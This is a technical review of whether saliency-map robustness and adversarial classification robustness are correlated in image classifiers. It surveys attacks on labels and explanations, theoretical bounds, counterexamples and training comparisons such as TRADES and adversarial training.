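# Are Explanation Robustness and Classification Robustness Correlated in Image Classifiers? The Evidence from Theory, Training Experiments and Input Loss Landscapes

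## The two kinds of robustness and how each is measured

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "dog" or "truck". The network computes its label using a very large number of numerical weights, so people who rely on classifiers often want an explanation too. The usual kind is a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the prediction. Perturbing the image by an amount too small to see can change either the label or the map. Classification robustness is how well a classifier keeps the right label under such a perturbation. Explanation robustness is how well the saliency map withstands small perturbations that leave the label unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether the two are correlated.

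A small change to an image can alter the explanation of a network's classification without altering the classification itself. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They computed the saliency map of a cat photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a dog photograph until its map closely resembled the cat's. The altered dog photograph looks almost exactly like the original, and the network gives it the same label with nearly the same class probabilities. They repeated the procedure on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods, using a standard network called VGG-16, and the label stayed the same in every case.

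On a single image, the explanation map can change while the label stays the same, but networks that resist attacks on their labels might still tend to resist attacks on their maps. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* that the link is weak at best, contrary to what they describe as a common assumption. Their argument and the possible replies to it both depend heavily on definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery published the study in December 2025.

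### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. The network computes a score for each class, and a final step (the softmax) converts these scores into probabilities. The map shows how fast the predicted class's score, before the softmax, would change if each pixel value changed slightly. Backpropagation, which computes how the loss depends on the weights during training, can also compute these derivatives if it runs all the way back to the input. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each channel, and Dombrowski and colleagues add their absolute values to get one number per pixel. If the class score were 3 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the second, the map would be 3 at the first pixel and 0.1 at the second for every image.

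Several other methods appear repeatedly in this literature. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value; for a linear model, the product is exactly what that pixel contributes to the score. Guided Backpropagation sets negative components of the gradient to zero at each non-linearity during the backward pass. DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference input, such as an average image, and passes relevance backwards in proportion to how far each neuron's activation differs from its value on the reference.

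The plain gradient can be close to zero for an important pixel if the score has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual image, and multiplying the average by the difference between the two. The resulting pixel scores add up to the difference between the class score of the image and that of the baseline. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) rely heavily on this property, called completeness, in the theory they present in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*. Chen and colleagues use all five methods, with Gradient × Input as the default.

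### Attacking the label and defending it

An attacker who wants a wrong label tries to raise the classification loss, which is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) defines an adversarial example as the input that maximises this loss within a small ball around the original image. Nobody can find that maximum exactly for a deep network, but projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues established as a standard attack in 2017, approximates it.

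The size of the ball, called the attacker's budget, limits how much the attack can change an image. For colour images, Chen and colleagues use the customary budget of 8/255. This means that no channel of any pixel may change by more than 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3 per cent of the range.

1. Start from the image, commonly with a little random noise inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss with respect to every pixel value.
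3. Move every value by a small fixed step, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, so that the loss rises.
4. Bring any value that has strayed beyond the budget back to its edge, and keep all values within the range of a valid image. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step. Chen and colleagues allow ten rounds.

(The "descent" in the name is a convention of optimisation. The attack climbs the loss.)

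Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack:

Acc_adv = (number of images i with f(x_adv,i) = y_i) / N

where f(x_adv,i) is the label for the attacked image, y_i the true label and N the number of images. The drop from ordinary accuracy can be total. A small convolutional network that Chen and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, labelled 79.08 per cent of clean test images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

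Adversarial accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the perturbation budget. Boopathy and colleagues trained a small network to withstand perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its accuracy under attack was 89 per cent at that budget but only 1 per cent at a budget of 0.35. PGD may also miss perturbations that cause misclassification, so adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true robustness at a given budget.

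The main defence is to train on attacked images. In the version due to Madry and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues abbreviate as MAT, each training step contains two opposed optimisations. PGD first perturbs the images in the current batch so as to raise the loss under the present weights; the training algorithm then changes the weights so as to lower the loss on those perturbed images. Formally, training looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

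max L(θ; x + δ, y), where no component of δ exceeds the budget.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the small convolutional network's adversarial accuracy from zero to 35.11 per cent and lowered its clean accuracy by about 14 points, to 64.85 per cent.

TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes that exchange adjustable. Its loss has two parts:

L_TRADES = L_sc(f(x), y) + α · L_adv(f(x), f(x_adv))

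Here f(x) stands for the class probabilities. The first term is the standard classification loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images. Only the first term uses the true label y, so the second penalizes changes in the prediction whether or not the prediction is correct. When the weight α is zero, training is standard, and a larger α puts more emphasis on robustness relative to clean accuracy. Varying α therefore produces networks with the same architecture but different classification robustness, which is useful for testing whether explanation robustness changes with it.

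### Attacking the explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, first showed that small perturbations can change the explanation without changing the predicted label. They were concerned about practical uses such as medicine, where a doctor may use the saliency map of a tissue image classified as malignant to decide where to take a biopsy. Two images that look the same and are both correctly labeled could lead the doctor to biopsy different places.

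They searched for the perturbation that changes the map most without changing the predicted label or altering any pixel by more than a set limit. The procedure resembles PGD, but it maximises the dissimilarity between the old map and the new one. In each of 300 rounds it steps along the sign of the gradient of that dissimilarity, then clips the result to the pixel limit. It returns the image whose map changed most among those that kept the original label. One variant lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and another moves the map's centre of mass across the image. On 512 ImageNet images these attacks did much more damage than random noise, though even random changes of 8 levels per pixel left an average overlap of less than 30 per cent between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after.

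These attacks are untargeted, meaning that any sufficiently different map will do. A targeted attack aims at a particular map, usually that of another image, as with the dog and the cat. Dombrowski and colleagues did this by minimising the sum of the squared distance between the current map and the target map and a weighted penalty on changes in the network's output, which keeps the label the same. Ghorbani and colleagues also used "targeted" for an attack that concentrates importance in a chosen region. In one example, they moved the focus of the map from a trailer truck to the cloud above it.

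Chen and colleagues build their measure of explanation robustness on the first of these terms. They call x_v the victim image and x_t the target image, write I(x) for the saliency map of x, and define the explanation loss as

L_e = ‖I(x_v + δ) − I(x_t)‖²

The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that minimizes this. Their stated objective limits the size of δ but lacks the penalty on output changes, although they describe the attack as leaving the predicted label unchanged. The same network produces both maps, so retraining it changes the target as well as the victim's explanation.

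Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which makes it hard to attack a gradient map by following the map's own gradient. ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope is either 0 or 1 and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The gradient map is already a first derivative of the class score, so the attack needs second derivatives of the score, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The attacker therefore can't use them to decide how to change the image. The map can still change a great deal when the image crosses from one linear piece of the network to another, but its gradient can't be used to predict these jumps.

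The remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), a smooth function that closely approximates ReLU when β is large and has a well-defined second derivative. Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. used the softplus network only to find the perturbation, then tested it on the original ReLU network, where it still worked. Chen et al. use softplus in all their networks, so their results are for softplus networks only.

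Chen and colleagues report the explanation loss, averaged over many pairs of images, at two points. They measure the starting loss when the victim image carries only a small random perturbation, and the final loss after the attack has converged. A high final loss means that the attacker could not bring the victim's map near the target, and they interpret it as high explanation robustness. For the ordinarily trained convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the loss by about 40 per cent, from 10.375 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.206 × 10⁻⁷.

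The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would give almost 100 million ordered pairs, so Chen and colleagues take a sample. They use a trained ResNet18 network to extract features from the images, sort the images into ten clusters by those features, and pick 15 from each. The 150 images make 22,350 ordered pairs. Images in the same cluster have somewhat more similar maps, with a starting loss of 13.726 × 10⁻⁷ for pairs within clusters and 15.437 × 10⁻⁷ for pairs across them.

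A low final loss can mean either that the attack moved the victim's map a long way or that the two maps were close to begin with, and the definition does not distinguish these cases. Suppose that one network's loss falls from 20 to 10 under attack, while another's falls from 6 to 5. The final loss ranks the first network as more robust, even though the attack halved its loss and only slightly reduced the second's. Explanation stability, which is how little a map moves from its own original, could well rank the second network higher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the starting loss does not measure robustness, and report it to show how hard the attacker's task was at the outset.

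### The loss landscape around an image

All these attacks change the image while the network's weights stay fixed, and their success depends on how the relevant loss changes as the image does. The input loss landscape shows this change. To plot it for the classification loss, one chooses a direction d in the space of images, adds it to the image x in growing amounts γ, and plots the loss of x + γd against γ. The landscape is flat if the curve hardly rises and sharp if it climbs quickly. Flatness is linked to classification robustness almost by definition, since an attack succeeds by finding a nearby image with high loss. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Xie and colleagues and by Li and Spratling for the finding that a flatter landscape goes with stronger classification robustness. Chen and colleagues' own plots for CIFAR-10 show flatter surfaces after adversarial training.

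For the explanation loss they plot instead

l(γ) = ‖I(x_v + γd) − I(x_t)‖²

with d drawn at random from a standard Gaussian distribution. The height of the curve is now the distance to another image's map. A random direction is also not the one an attacker would choose. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values (32 by 32 pixels in three channels), and a plot along a random line through so large a space can look level even if the loss falls steeply along a few particular lines.

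The input Hessian describes the local shape more fully. It is the matrix of second derivatives of a loss or score with respect to every pair of input values, so for CIFAR-10 it is 3,072 × 3,072. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of curvature, and each eigenvalue λ measures the curvature along its eigenvector. Moving a distance t in that direction adds about ½λt² to the loss, on top of the change due to the slope. Chen and colleagues compute the 20 largest eigenvalues for the explanation loss and average them over images, counting large values as sharp and small ones as flat. Eigenvalues measure curvature but not slope, so a tilted plane has a Hessian of zero even though the loss changes steadily across it.

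The Hessian of the class score and the Hessian of the explanation loss are different matrices. Ghorbani and colleagues use the first, H, because a small perturbation δ changes the gradient map by approximately Hδ. If the score is linear in the pixels, as in the two-pixel example above, H is zero and no perturbation can change the map. For the plain gradient map, the Hessian of the explanation loss is 2H² plus a term that combines the third derivatives of the score with the difference between the current map and the target map. Unlike H, it therefore depends on the target.

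A loss landscape over the weights shows how the loss changes when the data stay fixed and the weights move. Researchers study it mainly to understand training and how well a trained network performs on new data. Chen and colleagues name as an inspiration the finding of Wu and colleagues (2020) that a flat landscape helps classification robustness, but Wu and colleagues flattened the landscape over the weights, and flatness in one space does not by itself imply flatness in the other. An attacker who can change only the image moves through the input landscape, and the arguments about explanation robustness also concern the input landscape.

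### The belief and what people infer from it

Chen and colleagues say that prior work has widely assumed a positive correlation between the two kinds of robustness, and they name Boopathy and colleagues and Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, as examples, though the two sources make somewhat different claims. Boopathy and colleagues show that, under a suitable measure of the difference between explanation maps, it is hard for an attacker to change the label without changing the explanation. A network whose maps stay stable by that measure should therefore keep its labels too. They do not argue the converse, that a network with stable labels must have stable maps, and they remark that existing work had reached no agreement on how robust classification relates to interpretability.

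Huang and colleagues come closer to the belief that Chen and colleagues describe. They report a "strong correlation" between classification and interpretation robustness, based on a theoretical analysis and a comparison of training methods. In that comparison, adversarial training was surprisingly effective at protecting explanations. They interpret the comparison more cautiously, saying that better classification robustness "may lead to" better interpretation robustness. They also give a reason to expect some connection: a saliency map explains a particular predicted class, so whatever disturbs the prediction is likely to disturb the map.

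Chen and colleagues derive a testable prediction from the belief that classification robustness and explanation robustness rise together. Classifiers that resist attack have a flat landscape for the classification loss. If the belief is correct, they should also have robust explanations, and therefore a flat landscape for the explanation loss. The last step assumes that robust explanations correspond to a flat explanation-loss landscape, just as robust labels correspond to a flat classification-loss landscape. Chen and colleagues adopt this assumption by analogy and test it with SEP, a training penalty that directly flattens or sharpens the explanation-loss landscape. The analogy is unsafe under their own measure, since a network can have a high final explanation loss merely because its explanation maps for different images were far apart at the start. A robust classifier with a sharp explanation-loss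 landscape would therefore refute either the correlation or the analogy, but we could not determine which from the landscape alone.

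## Theory: what links the two and where the link breaks

Boopathy and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Dombrowski and colleagues have each proved a result that bears on whether a stable label and a stable saliency map must go together. These results all concern explanation stability, whereas Chen and colleagues measure a map's distance from another image's map.

### A changed label forces a changed map

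Boopathy and colleagues ask how little an attack can change the explanation if it succeeds in changing the label from y to y′. Here f_c(x) is the score of class c before the softmax, and I(x, c) is the saliency map for that class. A network has a map for every class, not only the one it predicts. For a photograph of a monkey, one map shows which pixels count towards "monkey" and another shows which count towards "fish".

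The main assumption is completeness, which means that the entries of each class's map add up to that class's score. Integrated Gradients satisfies it here because the baseline's score cancels in what follows. Class activation mapping (CAM), which combines the last convolutional layer's feature maps using the class's weights, also satisfies it, up to a constant factor. The plain gradient does not, and Gradient × Input, the default in Chen and colleagues' experiments, generally does not either.

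The change in the explanation is the average change in two maps, those of the old label and the new one:

D(x, x′) = ½ ( ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁ )

where ‖·‖₁, the l1 norm, adds up the absolute values of all the entries. Proposition 1 is that every successful attack satisfies

D(x, x′) ≥ ½ ( f_y(x) − f_y′(x) ).

The difference on the right is the margin, which is the original label's score minus the new label's score on the clean image. The proof takes four steps.

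1. By completeness, the fall in the score of y equals the sum of the changes in the entries of its map. A sum cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values, so f_y(x) − f_y(x′) ≤ ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁.
2. In the same way, the rise in the score of y′ satisfies f_y′(x′) − f_y′(x) ≤ ‖I(x′, y′) − I(x, y′)‖₁.
3. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the left side gives [f_y(x) − f_y′(x)] + [f_y′(x′) − f_y(x′)] ≤ 2D(x, x′).
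4. The network labels x′ as y′, so the second bracket is zero or positive. Dropping it and halving both sides gives the result.

Suppose that "monkey" scores 10 and "fish" scores 4. For the classifier to choose "fish" instead, the gap of 6 must close, and each unit of that change must appear in one of the two maps. The maps must therefore change by a combined total of at least 6, so D must be at least 3. The bound does not depend on the size of the perturbation, so the attacker cannot avoid it by using a larger one.

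The measure has to include the maps for both classes, because an attacker could leave the "monkey" score at 10 and raise the "fish" score to 11. The monkey map might then not change, while the fish map would change by at least 7. Xinyang Zhang and colleagues and Subramanya and colleagues reported in 2018 that fooling a classifier while keeping its explanation intact was not much harder than fooling the classifier alone, but they compared maps for a single class. The choice of the l1 norm also matters. A total change of 6 spread evenly over the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of only 0.11, so a Euclidean measure would give a guarantee about 55 times weaker.

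The bound is fairly tight in practice. Boopathy and colleagues computed both sides of the inequality for small networks and found medians of 9.82 and 8.11 on MNIST, and 4.36 and 3.54 on CIFAR-10.

The proposition also implies that if no perturbation within the budget can move the maps by as much as half the margin, for any rival class, then none can change the label. The maps' movement has to be judged against the margin, because dividing all of a network's scores by 100 would make its complete maps move 100 times less but leave every label as easy to change as before.

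The converse, that a robust classifier has robust explanations, does not follow. Explanation robustness requires an upper limit on how far the map moves while the label stays the same, but the proposition gives only a lower limit on how far it moves when the label changes. An explanation attack keeps the label, so y′ equals y, the margin between them is zero, and the inequality only requires a distance to be non-negative. Completeness fixes only the total of the map, so a two-pixel map could go from (5, 5) to (100, −90) while the score stayed at 10. If no attack within the budget can change a classifier's label, the proposition places no restriction on that classifier's maps, because it applies only to attacks that succeed.

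### Curvature in both bounds

Huang and colleagues do give an upper limit, for gradient maps. They take a differentiable loss ℓ and use its gradient ∇ℓ(x) as the map, and they assume that within a distance r of the image the gradient cannot change faster than a fixed rate K:

‖∇ℓ(x′) − ∇ℓ(x)‖ ≤ K‖x′ − x‖.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz continuous gradient. K bounds the curvature of the loss. For a smooth loss, it can be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the input Hessian anywhere in the ball. Huang and colleagues suggest using the Hessian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At any given point, this norm is at least as large as the largest absolute eigenvalue. They write it as a value at the image itself, which is enough only if the norm is no larger elsewhere in the ball.

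The limit on the map is just this assumption with the largest allowed distance put in: a perturbation of length r or less changes the map by at most Kr. The proposition itself concerns the loss:

|ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)| ≤ ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ r + ½Kr².

The bound comes from integrating the slope of the loss along the straight line from x to x′. If the gradient stayed constant, the loss would change by at most the gradient's length times the distance, which is the first term. But the gradient can change by up to Kτ‖x′ − x‖ over a fraction τ of the line. Multiplying this change by the distance and integrating over τ from 0 to 1 gives the second term, with its factor of one half.

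Both bounds contain K, so lowering the curvature tightens both, but only the bound on the loss also contains the length of the gradient. With a gradient of length 2, K = 4 and r = 0.1, the loss can change by at most 0.22 and the map by at most 0.4. Making the gradient a hundred times longer raises the bound on the loss to 20.02 and leaves the bound on the map at 0.4. Keeping the gradient at length 2 and raising K to 400 instead gives a bound of 2.2 on the loss and 40 on the map.

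How much the two kinds of robustness have in common therefore depends on which term is larger, which in turn depends on the budget. For a very small perturbation, the gradient term makes up nearly all of the total, because halving r halves the gradient term but quarters the curvature term. The curvature term is larger when Kr is more than twice the length of the gradient. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255 per input value, and a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by that amount has a Euclidean length of 1.74. At that distance, the curvature term is larger if K is more than about 1.15 times the gradient's length, so curvature could well matter for both kinds of robustness at realistic budgets.

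A limit on the loss guarantees the label only if it is below the level at which the label changes. One loss that Huang and colleagues use, J, is the highest probability of any other class minus the probability of the predicted class. It is negative on a clean image and reaches zero when the label is about to change. If J is −0.6, the label cannot change as long as ‖∇J‖ r + ½Kr² is below 0.6. Two networks with the same gradient and curvature can therefore differ in classification robustness because one is more confident.

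Huang and colleagues offer the argument to "hint the relation" between the two kinds of robustness, which it does, but they also cite it for a "strong correlation", which it does not establish. Both inequalities give upper bounds, and two quantities can have upper bounds that rise and fall together without doing so themselves. The assumption also fails for a gradient map in a ReLU network, because the gradient jumps at each kink and no finite K works for a ball that contains such a jump. The loss avoids this problem because it changes continuously across the kink.

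### The surface of constant output

An explanation attack keeps the classifier's output constant, so Dombrowski and colleagues base their result on the set S of all images with the same winning-class score, g(x), as the original. These images form a surface in the space of all images, and the gradient of g is perpendicular to that surface at every point. In the same way, the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line, which connects points of equal height on a map.

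An attacker who keeps the score constant must move along this surface. If the surface is flat, its perpendicular points the same way everywhere, so the map keeps its direction. A short move can change the map a lot only if the surface bends sharply.

Principal curvatures measure how much a surface bends. If a stick standing upright on the surface is carried a short distance along it, the curvature in that direction is how much the stick tilts per unit of distance. A flat sheet has zero curvature because the stick does not tilt. On a ball of radius 2, the stick tilts half a radian per unit of distance, so the curvature is ½ in every direction. On a pipe of radius 2, the curvature is ½ around the pipe and zero along it. The principal curvatures are the values for a set of perpendicular directions that includes the most strongly and most weakly curved ones. A surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions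 has 3,071 of them.

Dombrowski and colleagues divide the gradient by its length, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged, and call the resulting map h. Their Theorem 1 states that for two points p and p₀ on the surface,

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀).

Here λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood, and d is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that stays on the surface. The softplus activation has sharpness β, and the constant C depends on the weights. The theorem assumes that the network uses softplus activations, that the piece of surface is connected within the neighbourhood, and that the gradient's length there is at least some positive number c.

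The proof first bounds the Hessian of the score. Differentiating a softplus network twice gives a factor of β, because the slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 over a range of inputs that narrows as β grows. The norm of the Hessian is therefore at most β times a constant that depends on the norms of the layers' weights. For directions along the surface, the curvature is the second derivative of the score divided by the length of the gradient. Since the gradient is at least c long, no principal curvature can exceed the constant times β/c. The perpendicular turns by at most |λ_max| per unit of distance, so its total change along a path is at most |λ_max| times the path's length, and the shortest path gives the tightest bound.

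The length of the gradient enters here in the opposite way from the bound on the loss. A longer gradient makes the loss easier to raise. With the Hessian held fixed, it also makes the surface of constant output less curved, and so makes the direction of the map harder to change. If the largest second derivative is 4, the curvature is at most 2 when the gradient has length 2, and could be 40 when the gradient has length 0.1. A training method that shrank the gradient and left the Hessian alone would tend to protect the label while making the normalised map more fragile. (Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the gradient and the Hessian alike, and has no effect on the curvature of the surface.)

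The theorem does not fully cover the attacks that people run in practice. Attacks limit the straight-line distance between two images, while the theorem uses the distance along the surface. That distance can be far longer on a strongly folded surface, and Dombrowski and colleagues point out that two nearly identical images may then have drastically different maps. The theorem also does not cover attacks that change the winning class's score but keep the label. Staying on the surface does not guarantee the same label either, because it fixes only the winning class's score. The constant C sums products of weight norms over the layers, so the final bound may be far above the real curvature for a deep network. The bound goes to infinity as β grows and softplus approaches ReLU.

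Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation from a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus at a small β, and they keep the original network for classification. The small β tightens the limit on how much the explanation map can change, while classification robustness stays the same because the classifier is unchanged. One could object that the map then explains the smoothed copy rather than the classifier.

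The curvature account also doesn't cover some explanations in current use. Many recent image classifiers are transformers, which cut the image into patches and let each patch draw on the others through attention weights. A softmax makes these weights add up to one, and some explanation methods display them as the map. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, show that the stability of such a map depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the attention weights are spread. An attacker can change the map only slightly if every pattern the attention layer can produce is close to uniform, but much more if the layer can put nearly all its attention on a few patches. Under idealised assumptions about training close to convergence, they also derive that a higher learning rate leads to lower input curvature. However, they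 find that a higher learning rate also makes the attention layer's learned weights larger, and Zhai and colleagues had shown earlier that the lowest entropy the layer can reach falls as those weights grow. The same change in training could therefore make a transformer's gradient maps more stable and its attention maps less stable, so its explanation robustness depends on which kind of map is measured.

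### Two counterexamples

A linear classifier is the simplest case of a stable explanation map with a fragile label. Suppose the score of "dog" minus the score of "truck" is w·x + b, with 3,072 inputs and weights that are all either +1 or −1. The gradient map is w for every image, so the explanation is perfectly stable. An attacker who moves every input value by 8/255 in the unfavourable direction lowers the difference by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. Any image labelled "dog" with a smaller difference than that is then labelled "truck". The label's robustness depends on the size of the weights relative to the difference, since multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no label.

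This is consistent with Boopathy and colleagues' proof that a changed label forces a changed map, because the proof applies only to complete maps and the gradient map is not complete. For a linear score without the constant b, the complete map is Gradient × Input, which gives pixel i the value wᵢxᵢ. The attack leaves the gradient map unchanged but changes the Gradient × Input map by at least as much as the proposition requires, so whether the classifier's explanation is stable under this attack depends on the explanation method.

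The explanation loss of Chen and colleagues also gives an odd result for the linear classifier. When the explanation is the plain gradient, every image has the same map, so the distance between the victim's map and the target's map is zero before and after the attack. The final loss would therefore rank this classifier as the least robust, even though no attack can change its map.

For the opposite case, a steady label with an unstable map, take an image with a single pixel x and a class score of

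f(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x)

and let the only rival class have a score of zero throughout. The score never leaves the range from 0.99 to 1.01, so no perturbation of any size can change the label. The gradient is 10 cos(1000x). At x = 0 it is +10, and at x = 0.00314, where 1000x equals π, it is −10. A change in the pixel of about a tenth of the usual budget turns the strongest possible evidence for the class into the strongest possible evidence against it, according to the map. The second derivative reaches 10,000, and this is where the instability comes from. With K = 10,000 and r = 0.1, the bound of Huang and colleagues would allow the score to change by 51 from its value at x = 0. The real change is never more than 0.01.

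With only one pixel, an Integrated Gradients map can't change unless the score does, because the map is just the score minus the baseline's score. With two pixels, the map can change while the score stays the same. For example, let the score be 1 + 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) and the baseline be a black image. When both pixels are 0.5, Integrated Gradients assigns them +5 and −5. Raising the first pixel by π/1000 (about 0.00314) changes both attributions to zero, an l1 change of 10. The score is exactly 1 in both cases, and both maps add up to zero, as completeness requires.

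The same two-pixel score shows why the theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues requires a connected surface. The points where the score equals 1 form a family of parallel straight lines, which have no curvature. But the gradients on neighbouring lines point in opposite directions, so an attacker can reverse the explanation map by moving the input from one line to the next. The theorem does not rule this out, because the surface is disconnected in any neighbourhood large enough to contain both lines.

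Ordinary network components can produce much the same effect as a sine wave with such a short period. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives bounds for log-sum-exp networks, which compute a smoothed maximum of several linear functions. The gradient of such a network is never longer than M, the length of its longest weight vector, so a perturbation of length r can change the score by at most Mr. This limit holds for any amount of smoothing, which is set by ε, but the bound on the network's curvature, M²/ε, grows without limit as ε shrinks.

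With two linear functions, x and −x, M is 1 and the network computes a rounded version of the absolute value. A single softplus unit with β = 1/ε, plus a linear term, computes exactly this function. With ε = 0.001, the gradient goes from −0.995 to +0.995 as x goes from −0.003 to 0.003, while the score changes by less than 0.003. Making the corner sharper makes the map more sensitive near it without changing the limit on the score. A ReLU network contains many such corners, but how close real images lie to them, and how much the gradient changes there, have to be measured.

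### A shared cause without equivalence

High curvature in the input space can damage both kinds of robustness, so a training method that lowers it should tend to improve both. This is a good reason to expect some correlation among trained networks, but it does not show that one kind of robustness implies the other. Label robustness also depends on the margin and the size of the gradient, and a loss can stay within a narrow range while its gradient varies widely. The only implication that holds is from map robustness to label robustness, and it requires complete maps, two classes and a comparison with the margin.

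A flat classification loss does not by itself imply a flat explanation loss, though Chen and colleagues expect robust classifiers to have a flat explanation loss if the two kinds of robustness rise together. In the one-pixel sine example, the score is almost level, and so is the classification loss. But if the target map is +10, the explanation loss for the plain gradient is (10 cos(1000x) − 10)², which climbs from 0 to 400 as the pixel changes by 0.00314. Chen and colleagues' statement that better classification robustness does not guarantee better explanation robustness is therefore mathematically correct. Whether the two usually improve together depends on whether training methods such as TRADES mainly shorten the gradient, lower the curvature or widen the margin, and none of the three propositions shows which they do.

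## Comparing ordinarily and adversarially trained networks

The most direct way to look for a correlation is to train several networks by different methods and measure both kinds of robustness in each. Huang and colleagues did this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces), and their claim of a "strong correlation" rests mainly on the results. For each dataset, they trained one architecture in five ways: ordinarily, with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, with a penalty on the size of the input Hessian, with both penalties, and adversarially with PGD. They chose the two penalties because the gradient and the Hessian are the two terms in their bound on the loss.

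### Worst cases and rare cases

Huang and colleagues compare two saliency maps by their Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the maps have the same pattern and near 0 when the patterns are unrelated. They call two maps inconsistent if the correlation is below 0.4 and consistent if it is above 0.6, following a rule of thumb from a medical journal's guide to correlation coefficients. The correlation ignores scale, so doubling every entry in a map does not affect it.

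They then ask how badly the map can change within the budget, and how often a random perturbation changes it badly. To search for the worst case, they use a genetic algorithm, which needs only the network's outputs and its maps. The algorithm starts with 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of an image and scores each by how much its map differs from the original's. Copies whose label has changed get a negative score. Copies with higher scores are more likely to be picked as parents. Two parents swap a random half of their pixel values to produce two children, and the algorithm then randomly changes a few of the children's values, staying within the budget. It runs for 500 generations.

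On CIFAR-10, this search produced an average squared change in the map of 42.4, versus 0.59 for random sampling with the same number of perturbations. Huang and colleagues did not compare the search with a gradient-based attack, which might find even larger changes, so their figure may be below the true worst case.

To estimate how often a random perturbation changes the map, simply drawing perturbations and counting the failures would take too long, because the failures are so rare. Huang and colleagues use subset simulation, a technique from reliability engineering that breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones:

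1. Draw perturbations uniformly from within the budget.
2. Keep the tenth of them that change the map most while preserving the label, and note how large a change it takes to get into that tenth.
3. From these survivors, generate a full new set by small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the noted change.
4. Repeat until the correlation with the original map drops below 0.4, and multiply the estimate by one tenth for each round.

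Five rounds give a probability of 1 in 100,000. For ten CelebA images, the method needed 35,000 simulated perturbations, while plain sampling would need about 10¹⁵ for the same precision. Results are reported as ln P, the natural logarithm of the probability, and the simulation stops at −100, after about 43 rounds.

The corresponding worst-case measure for the label is J, the lead of the highest-scoring other class over the originally predicted class. J is zero or more once the label has changed. Huang and colleagues define J with probabilities, which would keep it between −1 and 1, but they report values above 40, so they must have used the scores before the softmax.

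### Five networks on CIFAR-10

Each robustness figure below is an average over 100 images, with a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. A robust network has a low J, a high worst-case map correlation and strongly negative values of ln P.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Worst-case J | Worst-case map correlation, label kept | ln P, label changes | ln P, map inconsistent, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
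| Ordinary | 87.8% | 42.58 | 0.02 | −31.55 | −18.63 |
| Gradient penalty | 87.6% | 42.34 | 0.01 | −27.31 | −21.77 |
| Hessian penalty | 77.9% | 8.99 | 0.08 | −76.29 | −99.20 |
| Both penalties | not reported | 8.47 | 0.06 | −71.65 | −98.49 |
| Adversarial | 70.3% | −0.67 | 0.25 | −92.57 | −100 |

Adversarial training gives the best result in every column except clean accuracy. It improves both explanation robustness and classification robustness, which is evidence that the two are associated. The same holds on MNIST, where adversarial training lowers J from 22.43 to −0.16 and raises the worst-case map correlation from 0.06 to 0.21, and on CelebA, where it lowers J from 51.08 to −0.45 and raises the correlation from 0.08 to 0.55.

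The adversarially trained network's explanations are still not robust by Huang and colleagues' standard. A correlation of 0.25 is well below their threshold of 0.4, so on average the search found a perturbation that kept the label but made the map inconsistent with the original. The MNIST result is also below the threshold. The average exceeds 0.4 only on CelebA, where it is still below the 0.6 needed to count as consistent.

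The label's robustness is modest too. If −0.67 is on the same scale as the other values of J, the predicted class is only about twice as probable as its nearest rival after the perturbation. The −0.67 is also an average. Since the probability of a changed label is above the floor of −100, the simulation must have found label-changing perturbations for some of the images.

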